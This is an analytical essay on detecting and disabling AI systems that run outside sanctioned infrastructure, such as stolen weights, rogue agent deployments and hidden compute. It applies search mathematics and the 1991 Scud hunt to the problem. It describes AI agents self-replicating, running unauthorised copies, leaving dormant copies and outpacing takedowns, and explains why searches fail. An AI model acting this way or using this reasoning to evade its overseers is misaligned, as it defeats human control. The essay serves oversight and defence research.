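# How hard it would be to find and disable AI systems running outside sanctioned infrastructure

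## What would have to be found, and how a search works

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Usually the developer, or a customer with the developer's agreement, runs it on sanctioned infrastructure, meaning computers where the people responsible know about the system and permit it. But models could also run elsewhere. A thief could run stolen weights in another country. AI agents (models that take actions on a computer, such as writing and running programs) could start copies of themselves that nobody approved. A company or state could fill a building with AI chips without telling any regulator.

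Specialists call the most serious of these cases "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology, in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describes it as a state in which the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier, safe condition. Most research is about preventing that state. Much less of it is about what to do afterwards, as Gruetzemacher pointed out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The less-studied questions include whether a determined search would find the system and disable it.

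The nearest thing to an official estimate of the danger comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents working inside those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. (The companies could strike out non-public details and could leave the exercise silently, which limits what outsiders can check.)

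### Three targets

Exfiltrated weights are weights that a person or an AI has copied out of the developer's systems without permission. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists exfiltration by a rogue human and by a rogue AI among the threats from models that companies use internally. The searcher is looking for a file. Weights on a disk draw hardly any power and send no traffic, so until somebody runs them, there is little evidence except records of the copying.

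A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for them, a definition close to METR's. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses the term more broadly, for any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures, which would include one where an employee skips the monitoring out of laziness. The narrower sense suits a search better, since there is no need to search for a system whose operator will disclose it. Redwood Research also separates deployments inside the developer's data centre from those outside. Deployments inside may be harder to prevent, but they are easier to end because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down, though at some expense.

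Undeclared compute means accelerators that their owner has not reported to an authority, even though a law or treaty requires it. (An accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, built for the arithmetic that AI models need.) Here the target of the search is the hardware itself, which may not be running anything objectionable.

A single case can involve all three. If stolen weights were running as agents in a hidden data centre, a searcher could start from the theft, the agents' behaviour or the building.

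### What a running system needs

Running an AI system exposes it because it takes accelerators, power, money, and usually a network connection. Each of these leaves a signature, meaning anything a sensor can pick up, such as heat, radio signals, power use, network traffic, or purchases.

The hardware an agent's copy needs depends on where the model runs. In the experiments of *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent built on an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody may download) had to copy the entire model and its software to a new machine and start it there. Each instance had four accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. An agent that called a model on a provider's servers copied only its own software and settings, and the copy was ready quickly. Such a copy can run almost anywhere, but it stops working when the provider closes the account. A copy that includes the model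 needs scarce chips but doesn't depend on a provider.

Power use rises with the number of chips. Four accelerators draw about as much power as an electric kettle. Ten thousand draw several megawatts, which a utility company can notice, and give off nearly all of it as heat, which a thermal camera can detect.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems beyond human control using public or nearly public information. It concludes that the most reliable place to look is network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. This works for agents that send requests to those companies. The study sorts deployments into cloud-hosted, embedded in other online software, hybrid, and entirely local, and the traces visible to outsiders shrink as more of the work moves onto local machines. Odd bills and patterns of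 chip purchases provide a separate financial trail.

Bollinger and colleagues based these judgements on published literature and 14 expert interviews, and had not tested their methods on a real incident. How hard a system is to find depends on who is looking. They rate the feasibility of spotting one as it replicates across other people's infrastructure as low for an outsider and high for somebody with a regulator's access to data.

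How hard a hidden system is to find also depends on what it is doing. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, power, industrial production and autonomous robots as the things an AI would need to function at global scale, and says some of them would be enough for it to survive in one place. A system trying to operate worldwide has to do things that many sensors can detect, whereas very few would detect one that only keeps running on a few chips in a rented cabinet, although it could also do less.

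### Why a military record bears on the question

Armed forces have decades of experience hunting machines that their crews hide on purpose, though nobody has that much experience hunting AI systems. The best-documented example is the mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile and then drives away. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken, 2020) attributes its spread to precision weapons, which can destroy fixed sites. Since the 1990s, nearly every nuclear-armed country except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles for this reason. Hunter and hider adapt to each other, so neither side's equipment can be judged alone. Bracken forecast that the advantage would shift towards the hunter as many kinds of sensor (drones, phone tracking, hacked computers, informants) repeatedly detected the same target.

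Unlike most laboratory tests, such hunts involve an opponent who uses deception, many vehicles that aren't targets, and very little time. After some hunts, investigators can also compare the hunters' claims with what was really there, as they did after the 1991 search for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers.

Unlike a launcher, software can copy itself, so hunters would have to disable every copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of themselves there.

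### The hunting sequence

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the pursuit of an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The same sequence fits a search for software reasonably well.

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. The doctrine warns commanders against sending out sensors with no idea of what they may collect. That warning is hard to follow for AI, because there may be no report of a theft or missing launcher to prompt the search. One possible prompt is an AI system acquiring resources beyond those its operators authorised, which the Institute for Security and Technology lists as a warning sign.

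Fixing a target means confirming what it is and where it is, precisely enough to act. For example, searchers who know that an agent somewhere is using stolen passwords must narrow this down to a particular machine with a particular owner in a particular country. Tracking means continuing to know where the target is. If the trackers lose it, they must fix it again and perhaps find it again, and a program can change machines without any physical movement for them to observe.

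In the step that the Air Force calls "target", staff choose a weapon that suits the effect they want, estimate the harm to bystanders, check the legal rules and obtain approval. According to the doctrine, this can take longer than any other step. For AI, the means might be a court order, a call to a hosting company or a cut cable, and the bystanders might be innocent customers who use the same machine. After somebody acts, the last step is damage assessment, which checks whether the target was real and is now disabled. Assessors looking for a destroyed launcher search for a wreck and try to tell whether it was ever a launcher, but for software they have to establish whether a copy left the machine before it went offline.

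*It's About Time* (Benitez 2017) gives the timings for a famous example of this sequence. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, four fifths of the way through the hour, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the site, leaving a crater. The process was remarkably fast, but it failed to kill Hussein, whom American troops captured that December.

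A search like this is less likely to succeed than any single step, because every step has to succeed. If each of six steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole search succeeds about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Perfecting one step raises that only to 33%. For the search to succeed 90% of the time, six equally reliable steps would each have to work more than 98% of the time.

Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. A good informant helps with finding, fixing and tracking together, and when successes cluster in this way the joint figure rises above 26%. It could in principle reach 80% if all six steps always succeeded or failed together. Hunters can also try again while the target remains within reach. Clustering does harm at the assessment step, since a dummy good enough to pass as a launcher before the strike may well pass as a destroyed launcher after it.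 The hunters then count a failure as a success and stop looking.

### How much searching it takes

For the first step there is a standard formula. The mathematician B. O. Koopman developed it from American work on finding submarines in the Second World War, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) sets out the derivation for rescue planners:

P = 1 − exp(−Wvt/A)

P is the probability that the searcher has detected the target. W is the sweep width, roughly the width of the strip that the sensor effectively covers as it moves. The searcher travels at speed v for a time t, and A is the area in which the target lies. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Wvt is the total area swept, counting any patch twice if the searcher crosses it twice. Dividing Wvt by A gives the "coverage".

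The formula can be derived by dividing the searcher's path, of length L = vt, into n equal pieces. Each piece sweeps an area WL/n, so it has a chance WL/(nA) of passing over the target and a chance 1 − WL/(nA) of missing it. If the pieces fall independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − WL/(nA))ⁿ, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the formula.

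Koopman's argument assumes a motionless target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the area, a searcher whose path wanders at random, and a sensor that detects everything within W/2 on either side and nothing beyond. The sensor assumption matters least. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that the result holds for almost any realistic sensor, because W is the only property of the sensor that affects it.

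An aircraft flying at 600 km/h with a sensor that sweeps a strip 2 km wide searches 12,000 km² in 10 hours. If the target is stationary somewhere in 30,000 km², coverage is 0.4, and a random search gives P = 1 − exp(−0.4), about 33%. Doubling the time raises this to 55%, not 66%, because more of the effort falls on ground the aircraft has already searched. Reaching 95% takes 75 hours. A perfect sensor flown in perfect parallel lanes would reach 40% after 10 hours and 100% after 25, when random search has reached only 63%.

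The Coast Guard treats those two curves as the lower and upper limits on how well an organised search performs. But a search can fall below the lower limit if the target moves. A search pattern planned for a motionless object works badly on one that drifts, and could work even worse on a target that deliberately moves onto ground the searchers have just left.

The same arithmetic applies to searching a list of sites. Suppose one of 1,000 warehouses hides a stock of chips and inspectors have time for 400 visits. They have a 40% chance of finding the chips if they record each visit and never repeat one, but a 33% chance if they choose a warehouse at random each time and keep no record. If the owner can move the chips to another warehouse at random between visits, keeping a record no longer helps, and the chance is 33% either way.

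### Two meanings of "dwell time"

Motion also limits t. In military use, dwell time is how long a target stays where it can be hit after it first becomes detectable. The U.S. Air Force uses "window of vulnerability" for nearly the same thing and tells staff to estimate it at the fix step because it determines how fast everybody else must work. If a launcher in the example above parks in the open for one hour, coverage in that hour is 0.04 and the chance of detection is about 4%. The other five steps have to fit into the rest of the hour.

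Computer security uses the same phrase for a different quantity, the time an intruder operates before anyone notices, which is more clearly called "time undetected". *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, reports that the worldwide median rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to some intruders who stay on devices at the edge of a network, where the usual monitoring software does not run.

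A long military dwell time helps the hunter, while a long time undetected hurts, so confusing the two reverses the meaning of the evidence. Time undetected also ends at detection, which is when the remaining military dwell time starts to matter to the hunter. An AI system on a rented server could have both a long time undetected and a long military dwell time if it ran unnoticed for a month and was still in the same place, easy to switch off, when someone found it.

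### The false-alarm problem

After detecting an object, a searcher still has to recognise whether it is the target. The U.S. Coast Guard's example is the International Ice Patrol, whose airborne radar shows ships as well as icebergs. The operators sweep overlapping strips to see each object at least twice, work out its course and speed, and discard whatever moves like a ship. The ships are clutter, which means objects that happen to look like the target to a sensor. Decoys are worse, since an opponent has made or placed them so that searchers mistake them for the target.

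When targets are rare, even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one of 100,000 rented servers is running exfiltrated weights, and that a test flags 99% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of other servers. The test will almost certainly flag the right server, but it will also flag about 1,000 others, so only about one flag in 1,000 will be correct. For a flag to be correct even half the time, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

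How bad this is depends on what it takes to check a flag. The test has cut the candidates from 100,000 to 1,000, which is excellent progress if the next check is reading a log file but close to useless if it is a police raid or an air strike. A second test of the same quality that errs on different servers would raise the chance that a flag is right to about 1 in 11, and a third would raise it to about 90%. This is why Bracken has faith in using many kinds of sensor. But the calculation assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, and a good decoy is designed to fool several sensors at once.

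Some signatures of AI systems are poor evidence. Bollinger and colleagues give a low value to activity that continues for days at a pace no human could sustain, because it is easy to mimic, and authorised agents also work through the night.

### Finding one and finding all

Everything so far concerns a single target. Suppose there are 50 independent copies, and searchers have a 95% chance of finding each. They will almost certainly find at least one, but on average they will miss two or three. Their chance of finding all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. To raise that to 95%, they would need a 99.9% chance of finding each copy. In the aircraft example, that would increase the flying time from 75 hours to more than 170.

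Spreading makes an AI system harder to remove and its existence harder to keep secret. Disabling 47 of 50 copies of a program that can replicate achieves less than destroying 47 of 50 launchers, because the three surviving copies may become 50 again. But even if each copy has only an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that somebody discovers at least one of the 50 is 92%.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that persistence becomes practical when the rate of replication exceeds the rate of takedown. If each of 50 copies makes another every ten days on average, five appear per day, so hunters must remove more than five per day to reduce the total. If they remove only four, the number of copies grows, and it grows faster as more copies replicate. How many copies hunters face at the start depends on how long the system ran undetected. At the same replication rate, a single copy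 that ran unnoticed for Mandiant's median of 14 days would on average have become about four.

Hunters who win the race may still not eliminate the system, because they can remove only the copies they can see. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which takes away a system's freedom to operate, from neutralisation, which eliminates it, and warns that a contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the restrictions ease.

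The 8% figure may still be too pessimistic, because real copies are seldom independent. They may share a payment account, a set of stolen passwords or a provider that runs the model for all of them, so an investigator who finds one copy can trace the others. If all 50 call the same provider, closing one account may stop them all at once.

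## Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991

In January 1991 a U.S.-led coalition went to war with Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. On the second night of the bombing Iraq began firing ballistic missiles at Israel, and two days later at Saudi Arabia. By the end of February it had fired 88. The missiles were Scuds, a Soviet design that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly about twice as far. Their warheads were small, and they typically missed their aiming point by 1.5 to 2 km. General Charles Horner, who commanded the American air forces, thought the Scud "a lousy weapon", according to a later U.S. Department of Defense account of the attacks. But the coalition's leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that the Arab members would then leave the coalition, so they sent many of their best aircraft to look for a few dozen truck-mounted launchers.

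The fullest account of the search is the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Operations and Effects and Effectiveness* (1993). The U.S. Air Force commissioned the survey from civilian and military analysts after the war. They had no access to Iraqi records, so on several points they had to infer what happened.

### What the hunters knew at the start

American planners used estimates of 28 fixed launchers at five sites in western Iraq and 36 mobile launchers (Rosenau, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, 2001). Some of the mobile launchers were eight-wheeled Soviet vehicles, and others were trailers adapted by Iraqi workshops and pulled by civilian trucks. The figure of 36 was uncertain. According to a postwar Pentagon study it was too low, but according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey the pattern of launches fitted a force of thirty-odd at most.

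Planners in Riyadh hoped that heavy strikes on the fixed launch sites in the opening hours would remove most of the threat. Aircraft bombed those sites on the first night, but Iraq never fired from them, so they were in effect decoys. Much of the mobile force, perhaps most of it, had left its bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months earlier. Intelligence analysts had seen vehicles disappear, but they reported each disappearance as a small, separate change and couldn't say where the vehicles had gone, so the planners did not recognise a general dispersal.

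A companion volume, the Gulf War Air Power Survey's *Weapons, Tactics, and Training and Space Operations* (1993), reports that analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had worked out the likely launch areas before the war from satellite pictures and the terrain, but that the campaign planners did not know this. The planners reached much the same answer in the first days of the bombing, when they noticed that Iraqi crews always fired at the missile's maximum range of just over 600 km. The launchers therefore had to be about that far from the known target cities. This narrowed the search to one area in the west and another in the south-east, but western Iraq alone covers some 75,000 km².

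### Patrols, ground teams and how to count them

The first aircraft sent to hunt the launchers were AC-130 gunships, which are large and slow. Their crews met low cloud and rated their early efforts "zero percent effective". On the night of 21 January one gunship narrowly evaded an anti-aircraft missile, and commanders stopped using gunships for the hunt after the night of 22 January.

Fast jets then patrolled both areas continuously. By day, pairs of A-10s followed the roads while their pilots searched with binoculars. At night, F-15Es watched the west and F-16s the south-east, using infrared sensors. Most patrols flew at about 4 km or higher to stay out of reach of Iraqi guns. Crews that found no launcher bombed something else, often a culvert or road bridge that might have sheltered one. Late in the campaign, B-52 crews scattered small bombs across the launch areas, hoping to hit or frighten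 launcher crews they could not see. According to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the hunt took up about a quarter of the F-15Es in the theatre and a quarter of the F-16s equipped for night attack.

Published totals for the air campaign against Iraq's Scuds differ by a factor of more than ten because they count different things. Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties against Scud targets (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). The Gulf War Air Power Survey explains that totals of this size include about 1,000 patrols that found no Scuds and attacked other targets, as well as support flights by aircraft that only carried sensors. It counts about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half of these hit fixed launch sites or possible hiding places, and about 30% hit factories and other support facilities. About 215, or 15%, were reported attacks on mobile launchers.

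British special forces had been in western Iraq since 20 January, and American teams joined them on 7 February. Schwarzkopf, the American general commanding the war, had doubted that ground troops could usefully search so large an area for what he called "nine, maybe ten trucks". According to Rosenau, the teams drove at night and hid by day, and each nation's teams covered several thousand square miles. A British sergeant recalled that the team could see a launch from thirty miles away across flat desert, and would then study the roads and guess where the launcher would go. Fog and sandstorms slowed the teams, and cloudy nights were too dark for their night-vision equipment. Iraqi troops captured most of one patrol that had chosen to go on foot.

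When a team found a target, its report passed through a control centre in Riyadh and an airborne radar aircraft before it reached a bomber. At least 50 minutes passed between identifying a target and bombing it. Some British teams lost patience and fired their own anti-tank missiles at the vehicles.

### How long a launcher stayed within reach

The coalition's first chance to destroy a launcher was before it fired. Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis, after years of practice against Iran, had cut this to under 30 without the coalition knowing. They also sent orders by buried cable or courier and avoided most of the radio and radar emissions that patrols might have picked up. A launcher therefore stood in the open for up to half an hour, but with almost no signature to help anyone find it. The Gulf War Air Power Survey rates the chance of destroying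 a launcher from the air before it fired as "very close to nil" at the start of the war.

Firing a missile revealed the launcher's position. American satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines registered all 88 launches, and patrolling pilots saw many of them. But Iraqi crews drove off within minutes. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air Force Magazine, reports that a launcher could be five miles (8 km) from the site within ten minutes, so an aircraft might have to search 78 square miles (200 km²).

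An extension of the search formula in the previous section shows what each minute cost. Suppose the launcher drives off in an unknown direction at speed u, here 0.8 km a minute. After t minutes it may be anywhere in a circle of area πu²t², which is about 50 km² after five minutes, 200 km² after ten and 5,000 km² after fifty. An aircraft with sweep width W and speed v covers an area Wv each minute, so its chance of passing over the launcher in any one minute is roughly Wv/(πu²t²). Adding these chances together from the aircraft's arrival at time τ onwards gives a total coverage of Wv/(πu²τ). The chance of ever finding the launcher is therefore

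P = 1 − exp(−Wv/(πu²τ))

The aircraft in the earlier example swept a strip 2 km wide at 600 km/h, or 20 km² a minute. If it arrives five minutes after the launch, it has at most about an 86% chance of finding the launcher. That falls to 63% after ten minutes and 18% after fifty, the delay when a ground team called in the strike. Searching for longer doesn't raise these limits, because the circle the launcher could be in grows faster than the aircraft can sweep it.

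The formula overstates the area to be searched, because Iraqi crews fired from places near main roads, and a launcher that keeps to a road could be in far fewer places than the circle suggests. But it also understates how hard the launcher was to find, because the crew could stop driving and hide it under a bridge or in a shelter, where no sensor on the aircraft could detect it.

The formula also shows that a poor sensor can reduce the chance of finding a launcher as much as a late arrival does. If the aircraft can detect a launcher only within a strip 200 m wide, it has an 18% chance when it arrives after five minutes, the same chance as it has with the better sensor after fifty minutes.

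Poor sensors seem to have been the larger problem in 1991. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches but located a target well enough to drop weapons in only eight of those cases. (Rosenau describes the 42 as sightings of launchers, but the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the source of the figures, counts launches.) The pilots had seen a flame in the dark, perhaps many kilometres away. By the time they pointed a sensor at the place, they were looking for one warm truck among others. Even when controllers could tell an F-15E crew which square mile a missile had just left, this was generally not precise enough.

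The U.S. Air Force had encountered this difficulty in a test before the war. In late 1990, in a trial called Touted Gleem, it sent F-111Fs, F-15Es and F-16s to find a real Scud launcher at night. The crews had precise coordinates and the launcher was stationary, but it was still "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat on the vehicle. A faster response could not have solved that problem. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was more hopeful. It thought a veteran F-15E crew had a pretty good chance of finding a launcher if the crew knew its position to within a kilometre or two. The wartime results were closer to those of the test than to the Board's estimate.

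Flying lower might have helped. The Israelis argued during the war that the patrols were too cautious, because they stayed high and circled near the launch areas rather than directly over them. Flying lower would have exposed the crews to guns and missiles, and nobody knows how many more launchers they would have recognised. In terms of the hunting sequence, the hunters had an almost perfect means of finding launchers but mostly failed to fix them.

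### About 100 claims and no confirmed kill

Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers during the war, and special forces claimed another nine to eleven. The Department of Defense says aircraft reported striking 100. A-10 crews alone claimed 51, though the prewar estimate for the whole mobile force was 36. The Gulf War Air Power Survey suggests that some of these 51 may have been launchers for a smaller rocket.

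No aircrew's claim to have destroyed a mobile Scud launcher has ever been confirmed. The Department of Defense concluded that most, and possibly all, of the objects struck were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like Scud launchers to a sensor. On 30 January, American commanders showed journalists a video from an F-15E and said that at least three, and possibly seven, of the vehicles in it were mobile launchers. They were probably fuel trucks. A pilot 4 km up at night had no chance of telling the best decoys from real launchers. United Nations observers, who supervised the destruction of both after the war, could not do so from the ground at more than 25 yards.

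United Nations inspectors counted 19 surviving mobile launchers, though Rosenau notes that this may include some that were only parts. If Iraq began with 36, as many as 17 are missing from the count, but they may not have been destroyed. The 36 was a guess, the 19 were only the launchers that inspectors knew about, and Iraq was concealing other weapons programmes from the same inspectors. The Gulf War Air Power Survey allows that a handful may have been destroyed. Its companion volume adds that the claim that aircraft destroyed none is as impossible to prove as the wartime totals.

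The error lasted so long because the evidence available during the war seemed to support it. In the first ten days, crews claimed to have destroyed many launchers, and some had persuasive video. In the third and fourth weeks, Iraq fired far fewer missiles, as it would have done if the claims had been true. Investigators did not grasp the full extent of the decoy programme until months after the war. Launches can fall because launchers have been destroyed or because their crews are waiting, so a drop in hostile activity, though a natural measure of damage, can't show which has happened.

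### Fewer launches

Defenders of the hunt argue that it suppressed the launchers without destroying them, keeping their crews from firing as often or as well as they could have. The launch rate gives this argument some support. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 days (1.5 a day).

The drop by itself proves little, since any army fires more when its stocks are full. A better comparison is the "War of the Cities" in 1988, when Iraq fired Scuds at Iranian cities and Iran made no attempt to hit the launchers. Iraq's weekly firing rate was about 34% lower in 1991 than in 1988. The Gulf War Air Power Survey estimates that Iraq had about 30% more missiles to fire in 1991 than in 1988, and assumes that without the hunt its firing rate would have been 30% higher too. On that assumption, the actual rate was 0.66/1.3, or about half, of what it would have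 been. If the extra missiles would not have raised the firing rate, the reduction was about a third.

However, according to the same volume, the launch rate in 1988 also fell after the first two weeks and then recovered, along a very similar curve, even though nobody was bombing the launchers. Crews had probably used up the missiles and fuel near their firing positions and had to wait for more. The shape of the 1991 curve is therefore not evidence of suppression. Only the lower overall launch rate is evidence of it, and that could have other causes, such as a decision to hold missiles back.

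The details of how Iraq fired are more convincing. It launched 71 of the 88 missiles in darkness, which suggests that its crews took the daytime patrols seriously. Crews fired 40 of the first 42 missiles in salvos, which are harder for missile defences to stop, but fired 27 of the last 39 singly. Iraq also shifted its fire away from Israel, which received 27 of the 50 missiles fired in the first twelve days but at most a third of those fired in the last twelve days. Meanwhile, Iraq began firing at a Saudi military base from a new area near Baghdad, closer to its presumed missile stores. Israel mattered more to Iraq's political plan, so Iraq probably did not make this shift by choice.

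Ground teams operated only in western Iraq, from where Iraq fired at Israel. Iraqi troops kept them out of the southern area, from where it fired at Saudi Arabia. Rosenau reports that after the first week the launch rates from the two areas were about the same. Aircraft patrolled both areas, so the comparison is not evidence against the patrols. It suggests that adding ground teams made little difference to the number of launches, unless Iraq would otherwise have fired more from the west.

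Suppression also wore off, and launches picked up in the fifth week. Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week. On 25 February, more than a month into the hunt, one of them hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people and wounding 97.

The hunt did better at its political purpose. Israel stayed out of the war and the coalition held together. Rosenau gives the special forces some of the credit, because sending elite troops showed the Israeli government that the coalition took the threat seriously. But the United States had also sent Patriot anti-missile batteries to Israel, and most people at the time believed the batteries were working well. It is hard to say how much the search contributed, but any contribution came from the visible effort rather than from launchers it found.

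The value of this kind of success depends on the target. A launcher whose crew is hiding from aircraft is still one launcher, and every night it doesn't fire is a gain, but an AI system might copy itself while it hides. The hunters also have to keep up the pressure, which in Iraq took a quarter of the best night-attack aircraft for less than six weeks.

### Targets that stay put and targets that scatter

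The same air forces did extremely well against other targets, such as Iraq's electricity system. It consisted of a small number of large plants that Iraq could not move or hide, and the coalition only needed to keep the power off until the war ended. This took about 280 strikes, and most of the system went down within a night or two.

At the start of the bombing, planners had two targets on their list for Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, one of them a uranium mine. By the end of the war they had eight, and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed that five were destroyed and two damaged. By October 1991 United Nations inspectors had found 21 facilities. Workers had also removed equipment and nuclear material from the known buildings, so some very accurate bombs hit nearly empty ones. By the middle of 1992 the inspectors had found and destroyed more of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes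 than the air campaign had, helped greatly by being able to enter sites, look around and return.

The Gulf War Air Power Survey concludes from such cases that bombing tends to succeed quickly or not at all, unless it destroys a country's whole industry. After the first attacks, the defender moves things, hides them and builds spares, so each further strike achieves less. The fixed Scud sites and the mobile launchers fit this pattern, except that Iraq had dispersed its launchers before the bombing began.

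Allied bombers had met the same difficulty in the Second World War, when Germany prepared to attack Britain with V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets. They wrecked the large fixed launching sites in northern France, but the Germans turned to smaller, simpler V-1 sites that were harder to recognise and easier to replace, and bombing failed to stop the launches from these. The Gulf War Air Power Survey says this campaign strongly resembled the Scud hunt in its intelligence work and in the political pressure behind it. But it also says that the Allies did not try to target the V-2's mobile launchers, and it calls the Scud hunt the first air campaign against a mobile ballistic missile force. The V-1 sites are therefore the better precedent, and they show that small, scattered targets can be much harder to hit even if they don't move.

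### Counting kills

The Scud claims were unusually bad, but inflated claims were common in 1991. In February, F-111F crews began dropping laser-guided bombs on Iraqi tanks dug into the desert. Crews and planners concluded from infrared video that most of the bombs had knocked out an armoured vehicle, although the flash of the explosion often hid the result. Analysts later re-examined attacks on three Iraqi divisions and could match only 35 to 45% of the craters they identified with a destroyed or immobilised vehicle. That excluded the 15 to 20% of bombs that had gone wide. Even so, one vehicle for every three bombs was a fine result for a method that few people had thought possible before the war. The counts mattered because the ground offensive was supposed to wait until half of Iraq's armour and artillery in the area was gone. The Central Intelligence Agency could not confirm the military's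 totals, which led to a serious dispute between them during the war.

*Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that many postwar claims about the performance of advanced weapons elsewhere in the air campaign were also overstated or impossible to verify. The same thing happened in Kosovo in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslav forces and claimed to have destroyed far more vehicles than were later confirmed.

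Crews attacking dug-in tanks had real targets that stayed in place, and they still overcounted their kills by a factor of two or three. For the Scuds, there were about 90 claimed kills and no confirmed kill from the air, so a commander in 1991 could not have corrected the total by dividing it by any number.

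## Iran's missile launchers in 2025 and 2026, and whether better sensors end hiding

In 1991 American satellites detected every Scud launch, but pilots could rarely recognise the launcher afterwards, and investigators never confirmed that an aircraft had destroyed one. Sensors, computers and weapons have improved greatly since then. If poor equipment was the main obstacle, mobile launchers should now be much easier to find and destroy.

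The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the best-known case for this in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons, especially nuclear ones, before the enemy can use them. A country can protect its missiles by hardening, which means putting them under concrete or rock, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate weapons have made hardening much less reliable, since a shelter that survives a near miss may not survive a direct hit. They argue that hiding is also becoming less reliable because there are more kinds of sensors, which watch for longer and deliver data faster.

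Bracken applies the argument to mobile missiles and forecasts that many kinds of sensor would together give the hunter the advantage. In the Cold War, satellites passed over only now and then, and agents seldom reported. Bracken expects AI to direct the newer sensors, identify the launcher in their data and send its position to a weapon.

### Keeping a launcher in view

The simplest way to watch a launcher is with satellite cameras. The company Planet has 21 small satellites that photograph a given place about six times a day, in enough detail to show objects half a metre across, and it plans to raise this to as many as 30 times a day. But cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, and Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that places on land have both only about 30% of the time. Using a year of weather records for four American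 submarine and bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

Suppose 30 passes a day came at even intervals, one every 48 minutes. A launcher in the open for half an hour would have about a 62% chance of being passed over. If only 30% of passes produced a usable picture, the chance of getting one would be about 19%. By the next pass, a launcher driving as fast as Iraq's did in 1991 could be 38 km away.

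Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar suits parked launchers because it combines echoes received at successive points along the satellite's path into a detailed picture. Moving-target radar picks out moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes. A searcher needs both kinds of radar to follow a launcher that keeps stopping and starting.

For radar coverage, Fetter and Sankaran rely on a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study that compared several designs for a satellite system to track mobile launchers. The most capable design had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution 20–40% of the time, with an average response time of seven minutes. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched fairly fast-moving vehicles 40–67% of the time.

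In seven minutes, a launcher moving at 0.8 km a minute could reach any point in a circle of about 100 km². That leaves far less ground to search than the 5,000 km² a launcher could reach during the 50-minute delays of 1991. However, a system that watches 40% of the time will keep losing its target and have to recognise it again among other vehicles. Coverage for 75% of the time would have taken 88 satellites, or 300 if the pictures had to show details of 10 cm. Each additional satellite cost about $1 billion.

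Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5–10 million each, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that satellites of this kind cover ground about 100 times more slowly than those in the 2007 study. At that rate, matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones, costing roughly $10–21 billion before launch. A large government could afford that, and the small satellites would also pass overhead more often.

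Drones can stay near a suspected launcher for hours, which a satellite in low orbit cannot do. But they cannot fly over a hostile country in peacetime, and in wartime its air defences may shoot them down. Together, these sensors would produce far more pictures than people could examine, so software would have to recognise the launchers and match each sighting with the next.

Fetter and Sankaran list many ways to defeat such software. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile nuclear missile whose launcher looked exactly like an ordinary lorry from the outside. No satellite picture, however sharp, could have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. A launcher force could also surround each genuine radio transmitter with hundreds of cheap decoys sending AI-generated messages. A hunter who has not seen any of these tricks in peacetime cannot know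 how well the software will work against them in war.

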